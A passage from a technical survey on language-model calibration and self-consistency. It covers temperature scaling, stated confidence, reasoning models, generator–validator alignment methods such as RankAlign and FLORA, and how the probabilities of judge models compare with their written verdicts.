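| Before the experiment | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.75 |
| After supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.19 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.70 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.63 |

On average, ECE fell with both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. These results don't quite support the statement in Xie and colleagues' abstract that both methods degraded the reliability of the model's confidence. The original Qwen3-4B had already gone through GRPO, so the experiment shows that further reinforcement learning leaves most of the existing overconfidence in place, but it can't show how the overconfidence arose. The excellent result of supervised tuning is a best case, because the training data included the same seven tasks and the same questions about correctness as the test.

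The error-rate column also helps in judging the effect of size. Xie and colleagues tested two families at two sizes each, without further training. ECE fell from 0.163 in Qwen3 4B to 0.116 in Qwen3 30B, and from 0.256 in Gemma 3 4B to 0.159 in Gemma 3 12B. But the larger models also made fewer errors, and the ratio of ECE to error rate barely changed, going from 0.75 to 0.79 in Qwen3 and from 0.92 to 0.87 in Gemma 3. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often; their confidence was still close to 100% on many of their errors.

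### Correcting confidence with a temperature

A temperature $T$ divides a model's logits, the scores from which it computes its probabilities. With two possible answers, this amounts to dividing the log odds:

$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of models they had tuned with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. For example, dividing log odds of 3 by 2.5 gives 1.2, which lowers the confidence from 95% to 77%.

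| Log odds | Confidence | Log odds ÷ 2.5 | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 | 77% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.4 | 92% |

The correction keeps the items in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. It also can't move an answer across 50%. With more than two options, each question's most probable answer stays the same, but the ranking of questions by confidence can shift slightly.

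Finding the right temperature requires questions with known answers. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) notes that researchers typically take these questions from the same distribution as the training data. A temperature fitted to trivia may therefore not suit legal questions. It is encouraging that one value worked on three sets of questions, but Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature can't fix.

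An experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that an overconfident model can rank its answers well and still give users very little control over how often it looks things up. They let Qwen3-4B look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence in between. After supervised tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. Yet when each version looked up about a fifth of the questions, accuracy rose by 7.9 points for the original model and 8.3 for the tuned one, so at that rate the original model picked out uncertain answers almost as well.

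### What no single temperature can repair

Temperature scaling can undo training that multiplied every log odds by the same number. But under the ideal formula in the previous section, preference training adds a term that depends on the reward. This is equivalent to multiplying every log odds by the same number only if the reward difference is proportional to the original log odds.

Suppose a calibrated model answers two questions with log odds of 1 and 2, or 73% and 88% confidence. If training multiplies both log odds by 2.5, the confidences become 92% and 99%, and a temperature of 2.5 restores them exactly. If training instead adds 3 to the first because raters like that style of answer, and leaves the second unchanged, the log odds become 4 and 2, or 98% and 88% confidence. The first answer now has the higher confidence, and no temperature can restore the original order because it divides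 both log odds by the same number.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found such a loss of ranking in Llama 2 7B. They sampled 12 answers to each question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. They describe their results as calibration, but they report AUROC values, which measure ranking.

| | Trivia, base | Trivia, chat | Search questions, base | Search questions, chat |
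|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 answers to one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 answers to each of 6 wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

When all samples used one wording of the question, the chat model was 8 to 10 points worse than the base model. Spreading the same number of samples over six paraphrases removed about half of that gap, while the base model's results hardly changed. Part of the gap therefore depends on the exact wording.

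Cox and colleagues didn't use token probabilities, so the remaining difference may overstate the damage to them. If a tuned model gives the same answer 12 times to many questions, those questions all appear equally certain, even if their token probabilities differ. Sampling at a higher temperature would produce more variety, but when the researchers tried this with GPT-3.5, the ranking improved and accuracy fell.

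Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, so a single temperature can't calibrate the model's confidence in both. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested tuned models only in the chat format, which leaves open how much of the miscalibration comes from the format.

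Some researchers have therefore stopped using a single constant to rescale confidence. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) assumes that post-training changes the scale of confidence by a different amount for each item. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) tests an adaptive temperature on two 7-billion-parameter chat models.

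On this evidence, much of the overconfidence on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions comes from the scale of the probabilities, which anyone with labelled examples and access to those probabilities can correct. Changes in ranking are harder to correct and have been large in at least one chat model. There isn't enough data to give a percentage for each, especially for models trained with much more reinforcement learning than those of 2022.

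### Stated percentages in chat models

Tian and colleagues looked for a way to measure a model's confidence when the company that makes it doesn't release token probabilities. They tested five chat models on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. To estimate a model's probabilities, they sampled ten answers to each question and took the share of the most common one. They compared this share with the probability the model stated when asked for its best guess, and with the probabilities it stated when asked for four guesses.

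The table gives ECE for four of the models, calculated first from the frequency of the sampled answer, then from the single stated percentage, and then from the percentage for the best of four guesses. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared differences, so the values are best compared only with each other.

| Model | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.068, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.234, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.389, 0.203 |
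| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.201, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.350, 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.345, 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151, 0.071, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.196, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.386, 0.231 |

The paper's main result is that stated confidence often halves the calibration error. On trivia, asking for a single percentage was enough to do this in three of the four models. On the other two sets, it helped much less, and it slightly increased Claude 2's error on science questions. Most of the gain on those two sets came from having the model list four guesses, which presumably made it consider alternatives. In the fifth model, Claude 1, a single stated percentage was worse than the answer frequency on both sets.

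Better calibration didn't always bring better ranking. Tian and colleagues also ranked answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy as they included less confident ones. On trivia questions, Llama 2 70B scored 0.793 with a single stated percentage and 0.865 with answer frequencies. On science questions, the scores were 0.648 and 0.707. Some of that gap may reflect more accurate answers rather than better confidence estimates, because the frequency method also picks the most common of ten answers.

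They then fitted a temperature to each method. On science questions, GPT-4's error fell from 0.219 to 0.165 with answer frequencies and from 0.201 to 0.084 with stated percentages, so more of the error in the stated percentages came from their scale. However, ten samples give only a crude estimate of answer frequency. If all ten answers agree, the frequency is 100%, and no temperature can change it because the log odds are infinite. Doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 didn't meaningfully improve calibration, so the small sample probably isn't the whole explanation.

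*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compares two measures of confidence on difficult exam questions, using three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first is the average log probability of the tokens in a model's answer. The second is the probability of "YES" when the model is asked, before answering, whether it is confident it can answer correctly.

| AUROC | Token probabilities of the answer | "Are you confident?" |
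|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.714 | 0.562 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.614 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.678 | 0.638 |

Token probabilities ranked answers better in every family, but their lead ranged from about 4 points to 15. On trivia questions, they averaged 0.782 against 0.703. Nguyen suggests that the lead depends on whether the developer's RLHF emphasised calibration or helpfulness, but acknowledges that three models can't establish this. The comparison also favours token probabilities, because the model must assess its confidence before answering. The result doesn't contradict the advantage of stated percentages in much larger models, because "YES" is a verdict probability and the comparison measures ranking, on which stated percentages had a mixed record.

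### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, trying alternatives and revisiting earlier steps. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary tuned models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

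The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count is less reliable because two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical figures throughout the main results, which looks like an error. Calibration also improved in other pairs. On trivia, ECE fell from 0.129 in Qwen 2.5 to 0.042 in a reasoning model built on the same base, with nearly equal accuracy (71.8% and 72.7%). In the GLM-4 pair, ECE fell from 0.084 to 0.029, and AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.777.

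On a harder set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary one (57% compared with 64%) but still better calibrated, so higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement in calibration. But ECE on these questions was still about 0.2 for both the Qwen and GLM reasoning models, so their stated confidence was still far too high.

Tian and colleagues found no benefit from step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3.5. Yoon and colleagues attribute the change to how reasoning models work through a problem. In these models, calibration improved steadily as the chain of thought went on, and it dropped when the researchers removed the backtracking and the exploration of alternatives. Ordinary models didn't show this steady improvement, but their calibration did improve when the prompt contained examples of this kind of reasoning. The effect resembles the earlier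 gain from asking for four guesses, since both methods make the model consider other answers before it states a number.

Reasoning can have the opposite effect on confidence measured from a model's answer distribution. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* describes a case in which the model was underconfident because its most common answer was right almost every time but had well under 100% of the probability. The paper's explanation is that calibration requires a model to have its distribution of answers available before it starts writing, and a model that works out the answer along the way doesn't.

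The comparison at 32 billion parameters tests the effect of reasoning with size held fixed, so it doesn't show whether stated confidence improves as models grow. GPT-4's single stated percentages were better calibrated than GPT-3.5's by 0.03 to 0.04 on all three 2023 question sets, but those models also differ in training and accuracy.

### Missing figures for current models

Developers of most current models don't publish the figures needed to continue these comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration measurements in any of them. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The GPT-4 report included a calibration measurement, but later releases didn't.

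They argue that every benchmark should report calibration beside accuracy. This would take little extra work for multiple-choice, short-answer, maths and coding questions, because it requires only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. They also argue that omitting calibration affects training. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for the score reward confident guessing. The proposal is harder to apply to long, open-ended answers, because researchers haven't agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for them.

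Anyone publishing an ECE would also have to specify whether it was computed from token probabilities or stated confidence, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider stated confidence more important in deployment, because users and other programs usually receive only the text. When a closed model is used as an overseer, stated confidence may be the only measure available, and the operator would have to check it against cases with known answers.

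## Whether the two readings agree case by case, and whether training can align them

An operator without known answers to check against can still compare a model's two readings and examine the cases where they differ. This comparison misses errors that both readings share. Training can bring the readings much closer together, but some of the disagreements it removes would have revealed mistakes. No study discussed here shows that model size alone increases agreement.

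### Disagreement as a warning

Suppose both readings choose between two options and have the same error rate $e$. When only one is wrong, they disagree, and a person can look into the case. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer and nothing looks amiss. With $\kappa$ calculated on right and wrong answers, as in the first section, disagreement exposes this share of either reading's errors:

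$$(1-\kappa)(1-e)$$

The table applies the formula to 10,000 items and an error rate of 10%, so each reading makes 1,000 errors in every row.

| Kappa | Disagreements | Errors exposed | Errors hidden by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1,350 | 675 | 325 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 90 | 910 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Song and colleagues' kappa of about 0.25 would put their models near the second row if both readings were equally accurate. But disagreement doesn't show which reading is wrong. In the Ukrainian data for Gemma 3 4B, the prompted answer was the wrong one in 60% of the disagreements.

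Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested a related warning sign, inconsistent answers, on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered financial exam questions in up to ten ways, for example by rewording them or shuffling the options, and checked whether the answers stayed the same. Inconsistent answers were wrong 34% of the time and consistent ones 6%, but consistent answers were so much more common that they still contained 60% of all errors.

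A second model helped less than it would have if the two models' errors were independent. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected under independence. Zhang and colleagues put the ratio of observed to expected shared errors at 3.54, apparently because they counted only the 159 shared errors that were also consistent. Counting all 282 gives 6.3. Their method uses only written answers, so it can't show how many of these errors string probability would have exposed.

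### The generator-validator gap

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7+8, but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues used this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (2023) to introduce a measure of how well a model's judgments match its own answers. The model first produces an answer as a generator, then judges that answer as a validator.

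A model that called all its own answers correct would never contradict itself. To keep such a model from scoring perfectly, Li and colleagues either asked for a right or a wrong answer at random, or had the model pick its answer from two options in random order, so chance is 50%. Averaged over five tasks, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time and GPT-4 75.8%. GPT-4's consistency ranged from 95% on trivia to 52% on a task in which an assigned persona conflicted with the request.

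Both answers in this test are written text. Later work replaced them with scores. For a question $x$ and a candidate answer $y$, the generator score $l_G$ and the validator score $l_V$ are

$$l_G = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(y\mid x)}, \qquad l_V = \log\frac{p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y)}{p(\text{No}\mid x,y)}$$

The validator score is a verdict probability expressed as log odds. The generator score is the string probability of an answer, given the question. Unlike the direct measure in earlier sections, the generator score doesn't come from a minimal pair, so the effect of rare words doesn't cancel out. As an example of a noble gas, "oganesson" may get a lower generator score than "helium" just because people use the word less often.

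### RankAlign

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, measure the gap as the correlation between $l_G$ and $l_V$ over all candidate answers to all questions, including answers the model would be unlikely to produce. Gemma 2 2B, for example, said "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". The mismatch was reversed for olives, where "fruit" was the most likely continuation but the model answered "No" when asked whether an olive is a fruit.

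The correlation can be high simply because both scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers therefore also calculated it separately for right and wrong answers. For Gemma 2 2B on category questions like the one about poodles, the correlation was 0.76 overall but only 0.55 among right answers and 0.45 among wrong ones.

The training changes the validator's ranking to match the generator's:

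1. Compute the generator's log probability for each question and answer. To save work, the generator score uses only the answer's first token.
2. Draw two of these question-answer combinations at random, and keep them if their log probabilities differ by at least 2.5, which is a factor of about 12.
3. Ask the validator question about both. Call the one with the higher generator probability $w$ and the other $l$.
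4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(\text{Yes}\mid w) - \log p(\text{Yes}\mid l)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 1.10 if "Yes" has a probability of 0.4 for $w$ and 0.8 for $l$, and 0.41 if the two probabilities are swapped. The loss uses no information about which answer is right.

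The next table shows the correlations before and after training. The test sets for the last two tasks contain only right answers.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.76 → 0.94 | 0.79 → 0.95 | – |
| Word substitution | 0.58 → 0.77 | 0.54 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.06 → 0.60 | 0.09 → 0.54 | – |
| Trivia | 0.19 → 0.57 | 0.13 → 0.70 | 0.19 → 0.65 |

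The correlation rose by about 0.32 on average, on a scale that ends at 1. The abstract describes this gain as closing the gap by 31.8%, but that figure isn't the share of the gap that closed, which was about three quarters for Gemma on categories.

Training also made some verdicts useless. All the trivia answers in the test were right, and Llama 3.2 3B accepted every one of them before training but only 5% afterwards. The instruction-tuned version accepted 64% before training and none afterwards. This can happen because the loss depends only on the ratio between two probabilities of "Yes", so both can become tiny. A lower threshold could recover some right answers, but a user who reads the written verdict would see "No" almost every time.

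Training to align the two readings can also make the generator worse, since both use the same weights. On trivia, Gemma's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first, fell from 0.53 to 0.10, while Llama's stayed between 0.47 and 0.48.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues compared their method with an older one from Li and colleagues, which fine-tunes a model on the cases where its generator and validator already agree. On word substitution, the older method raised the share of Gemma's answers that Gemma itself endorsed from 41.5% to 93.4%, but the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.55. A model that always says "Yes" would score 100% on this version of the test, so the endorsement rate is weak evidence of consistency.

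### FLORA and the frequency of answers

Even a consistent speaker would say "heart attack" more often than "myocardial infarction", while accepting both as correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, therefore ask how a rational speaker's two scores should relate.

Their speaker is unsure which answers are right and gives answer $y$ a probability $p_V(y)$ of being right. When asked a question, the speaker settles on one possible set of right answers, in proportion to its beliefs, and picks an answer from that set. It never gives an answer that it takes to be wrong. Let $a(y)$ be the average probability of picking $y$ when $y$ is in the set. The generator probability is then

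$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,a(y)$$

If someone asks for a wrong answer instead, the speaker picks from outside the set. With $b(y)$ as the average probability of picking $y$ when $y$ is outside it,

$$p_{G'}(y) = \big(1-p_V(y)\big)\,b(y)$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)}\cdot\frac{b(y)}{a(y)}$$

If a word's frequency affects right and wrong answers equally, $b(y)/a(y)$ is close to 1 and can be dropped. Suppose a speaker is 90% sure that each of two answers is right, and word frequency multiplies the probability of giving the common one by 0.5 and the rare one by 0.01, whether the speaker is asked for right or wrong answers. The generator probabilities for right answers are then 0.45 and 0.009, a factor of 50 apart. For wrong answers, they are 0.05 and 0.001. Dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives 9 in both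 cases, which matches the validator's odds of 0.9 to 0.1.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about $b(y)/a(y)$ is hard to check. It probably doesn't hold literally, because most questions have far more wrong answers than right ones, so each wrong answer gets a smaller share. But they calculate correlations separately for each question, and a ratio that is the same for every answer to a question wouldn't change that question's correlation.

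In practice, they correct the generator's log probability for an answer by subtracting the answer's log probability either after a request for a wrong answer or without any question. They tested Gemma 2 9B on naming members of a category and following checkable instructions (IFEval), and Gemma 4 31B on writing Python functions (HumanEval). Both models were tuned.

| Correlation before any training | Categories | IFEval | HumanEval |
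|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.315 | 0.163 | 0.341 |
| Minus log probability as a wrong answer | 0.480 | 0.253 | 0.385 |
| Minus log probability without a question | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.224 |

Some of the apparent gap therefore comes from how researchers measure it. The second correction lowered the correlation on HumanEval, although according to the paper's text both corrections raised it on every task.

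FLORA, the training method, works in the opposite direction from RankAlign. Using the corrected generator score, it trains the generator to rank two answers to the same question in the same order as the validator does. It also trains on some answers labelled right or wrong, and skips pairs in which the validator's ranking conflicts with a label. The table shows the correlations after training, using the better of FLORA's two versions for each model.

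| Task and model | Before | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 0.480 | 0.752 | 0.738 |
| Categories, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.429 | 0.704 | 0.694 |
| IFEval, Gemma 2 9B | 0.355 | 0.299 | 0.628 |
| IFEval, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.215 | 0.328 | 0.447 |
| HumanEval, Gemma 4 31B | 0.224 | 0.409 | 0.763 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.304 | 0.695 | 0.685 |

FLORA is clearly ahead on IFEval and for Gemma on HumanEval, while RankAlign is slightly ahead in the other three cases. Gemma's starting value of 0.224 on HumanEval exaggerates the gain because it uses the correction that lowered the correlation. With the other correction, the starting value would have been 0.385.

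After FLORA training, Gemma's generator also got better at ranking correct HumanEval programs above incorrect ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.729 to 0.942, compared with 0.845 for ordinary fine-tuning with labels. With Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning did better than FLORA (0.941 against 0.889). The models ranked fixed sets of programs, mostly written by other models, so these results don't show that a trained model writes better programs itself.

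### Size and tuning

The few available comparisons of model size give mixed results. Li and colleagues tested Alpaca models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on two of the same tasks. The larger one was more consistent at changing a text's style (75.9% against 60.7%) but less consistent on harmful questions (51.6% against 58.1%). GPT-4 was slightly less consistent than GPT-3.5. The RankAlign and FLORA experiments don't compare sizes within a model family.

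Tuning has no clear effect either. Before RankAlign training, the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B had a lower correlation than the base version on word substitution (0.50 versus 0.54) and a higher one on trivia (0.19 versus 0.13). The base version's validator prompts also included worked examples, so these differences may not be due to tuning alone.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models answered paraphrased questions more consistently. This is consistency within one reading, not agreement between the two. The larger models were also more accurate, and higher accuracy alone raises raw agreement.

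The same problem affects Song and colleagues' finding that larger models' answers match string probabilities better over the full set of sentences. A convincing test would compare several sizes of one model family and correct for accuracy. Increasing size could even widen the gap if models' ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them, as *UQ* (2025) reports.

### What alignment removes

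Agreement can keep rising after accuracy stops improving. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca 30B in three rounds. The table averages their results over six tasks, which use different quality measures, so the last two columns are only a rough guide.

| | Consistency | Validator accuracy | Generator quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.1% | 79.9% | 63.9% |
| Round 1 | 85.9% | 87.2% | 76.4% |
| Round 2 | 93.0% | 88.3% | 77.5% |
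| Round 3 | 94.1% | 88.4% | 73.9% |

The first round of training improved every measure, presumably because answers on which the two roles agree are more often right and so make better training data. Between the first and third rounds, consistency rose by another 8 points while the generator got slightly worse. On one arithmetic task, consistency rose from 82% to 97% while the share of correct answers fell from 63% to 48%.

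Among models not specially trained to make the two readings agree, more agreement may accompany more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), ten leading models produced something to a specification and then judged whether it met the specification. In one task, models rewrote a question to make "none of the above" correct and then had to solve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with higher overall agreement repeated more clinical mistakes from a physician-validated list (p = 0.036).

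That result compares only ten models, and the link was not significant within individual models (p = 0.66). Some models may approve whatever they see, including mistakes, which would raise their agreement scores. Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to distinguish this tendency from real consistency.

In the table at the start of this section, a person who correctly resolves all 1,350 disagreements at a kappa of 0.25 leaves 325 errors. If training raises kappa to 0.9, the error rate has to fall from 10% to about 3.6% to leave the same number of errors. The person would then have only about 70 disagreements to resolve, so alignment can still be worthwhile when review is expensive.

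RankAlign and FLORA remove the independence between generator and validator in different ways. RankAlign trains the validator to follow the generator, so the validator can learn the generator's mistakes. On categories, the correlation between their scores among right answers alone rose from 0.55 to 0.88 in Gemma 2 2B, while the validator's AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.935. FLORA mostly preserved the validator's accuracy, with losses of up to 3 points on categories and gains elsewhere. But it trains the generator to favour answers the validator accepts, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones the validator misses. Neither paper's metrics measure shared errors directly.

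After RankAlign, an operator can keep a copy of the original model as the validator. That copy is less useful after FLORA, because the generator has learned the validator's preferences. The operator would then have to check the generator against known answers or another model, but the models that Zhang and colleagues tested shared far more errors than chance would predict.

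## Judge models: the verdict's probability against the written verdict

When a judge model answers without reasoning first, the probabilities behind its verdict usually contain more information than its written verdict. When it reasons first, those probabilities often move so close to 0 and 1 that they nearly match the written verdict. This smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the judge is more accurate. In the most detailed comparison so far, the gap shrank mainly because the probabilities became less useful.

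Both readings are prompted judgments, so the gap between them is separate from the accuracy gap, which compares prompting with string probability.

### How a model serves as a judge

Developers use judge models to rank chatbots, supply rewards for training and decide which answers a person should check. A judge may score each response, choose the better of two responses, or answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a solution is correct. The operator normally keeps only the written verdict.

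If a judge model always writes its most probable token, its probabilities and its written answer give the same verdict on a single yes-or-no question. A probability of 0.55 for "Yes" and one of 0.99 both produce a written "Yes". The probabilities are useful when the operator has to compare responses, combine answers from both orderings of a pair, or choose which verdicts to check first.

If the judge gives scores from 1 to $K$, the probabilities $p(k)$ of the score tokens form a distribution. The written score is its mode, the most probable value. The operator can use the mean instead:

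$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,p(k)$$

Here is an invented example with scores from 1 to 5.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Written score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Response B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.5 |

The written scores are tied, while the means favour A.

### Mean scores against written scores

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how much using the mean improves a judge's accuracy. Their judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, an open model tuned to evaluate other models. The test items came from RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse response, and from the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which human raters were unanimous. A correct preference earned one point and a tie half a point.

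The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because they combine the same four judges with three formats, five sets of items, and prompts with or without reasoning. Some of the differences are large. When the judges scored one RewardBench response at a time on a nine-point scale, without reasoning, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

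Ties account for nearly all of these gains. GPT-4o's written scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better response 72% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so using the mean on these pairs adds 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 points of the 4.0-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 points of 7.1. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

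When the scale had 99 possible scores instead of nine, GPT-4o's written scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole score produced ties on only 3%.

Probabilities also help when a judge's choice depends on the order of the responses. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama reason and then say whether one response was better than, worse than or equal to the other, once in each order. Combining the two written verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the two probability distributions and then taking the most probable verdict gave 73.1%. In the Ukrainian study, the base version of Gemma 3 12B also gave contradictory answers in the two orders, even though its margins were informative.

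When GPT-4o ranked a whole list of responses, which leaves no ties to break, the mean was no more accurate than the written ranking (85.9% against 86.8% on MT-Bench). It still gave a better estimate of how strongly human raters preferred one response, with a mean squared error of 0.133 against 0.168.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also report in *JudgeMoE* that scores computed from the whole probability distribution usually outperform written scores, though the best score range varied by judge and dataset.

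### Yes-or-no verdicts and internal signals

For yes-or-no judges, the benefit lies in ranking, meaning that the operator can check the least certain answers first. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve maths problems and then judge their own solutions. With $q$ for the probability of a token at the position of the verdict, they computed

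$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{q(\text{YES})}{q(\text{YES}) + q(\text{NO})}$$

where each $q$ adds up the different spellings of the same word. They compared this with a probe on the model's internal activations. At the position of the verdict, they recorded the outputs of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They kept the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong solutions in the training data, and trained small neural networks on them.

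The table shows AUROC for three ways of rating the same solutions. MATH is a harder set of maths problems than GSM8K. The last column, calculated from the published error rates and recall, shows how many of the lowest-rated 5% of solutions were wrong.

| | Written verdict | $p(\text{YES})$ | Probe | Wrong among lowest 5%, $p(\text{YES})$ → probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 32% → 59% |
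| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 50% → 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 43% → 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 73% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 85% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 79% → 100% |

Llama's written verdicts were barely better than random guessing, with an AUROC just above 0.5, but its probabilities still ranked solutions moderately well. The comparison somewhat favours probabilities, because a written verdict can only divide the solutions into two groups.

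Probabilities can rank answers well even when almost all of them are close to 0 or 1. Between 68% and 96% of $p(\text{YES})$ values were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Gemma had the highest share of these values on GSM8K, yet its AUROC there was 0.848.

In Qwen's results on GSM8K, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than $p(\text{YES})$ but found more errors among the lowest 5%. This is possible because AUROC reflects every possible review budget. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong answers and $R(m)$ is the share of errors found by reviewing a fraction $m$ of the answers, then

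$$\int_0^1 R(m)\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

An operator who can review only one answer in 20 needs to know $R(0.05)$, which can differ between two scores with the same average.

The probe's advantage depends on having thousands of labelled answers from the same model and task, while $p(\text{YES})$ needs none. When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the test dataset's own problems, and in five of six cases it did worse than $p(\text{YES})$. The two datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and the maximum length of replies, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop.

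A probe trained to predict correctness may partly detect the model's belief about whether its answer is correct. That belief usually matches the answer's actual correctness, and the experiment didn't isolate the cases where they differ. An internal signal would be most valuable to an overseer in those cases.

### When the first token isn't the verdict

A verdict probability is useful only if the researcher reads it at the point where the model gives its verdict. On the exam questions described earlier, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that the likeliest answer letter at the start of a reply often differed from the answer in the full text. They also gave the same six models 414 survey questions about public issues. The mismatch rate fell from 66.2% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to 13.3% in the 70-billion version. Refusals explain part of the difference, since the smallest model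 refused up to about half of the questions and the largest less than 10%.

Worked examples can also distort the first token. When the prompt contained a sample question with the answer "C", the most likely first letter for the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt strictly instructed the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options. When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers were also more consistent than the first-token answers in five of the six models.

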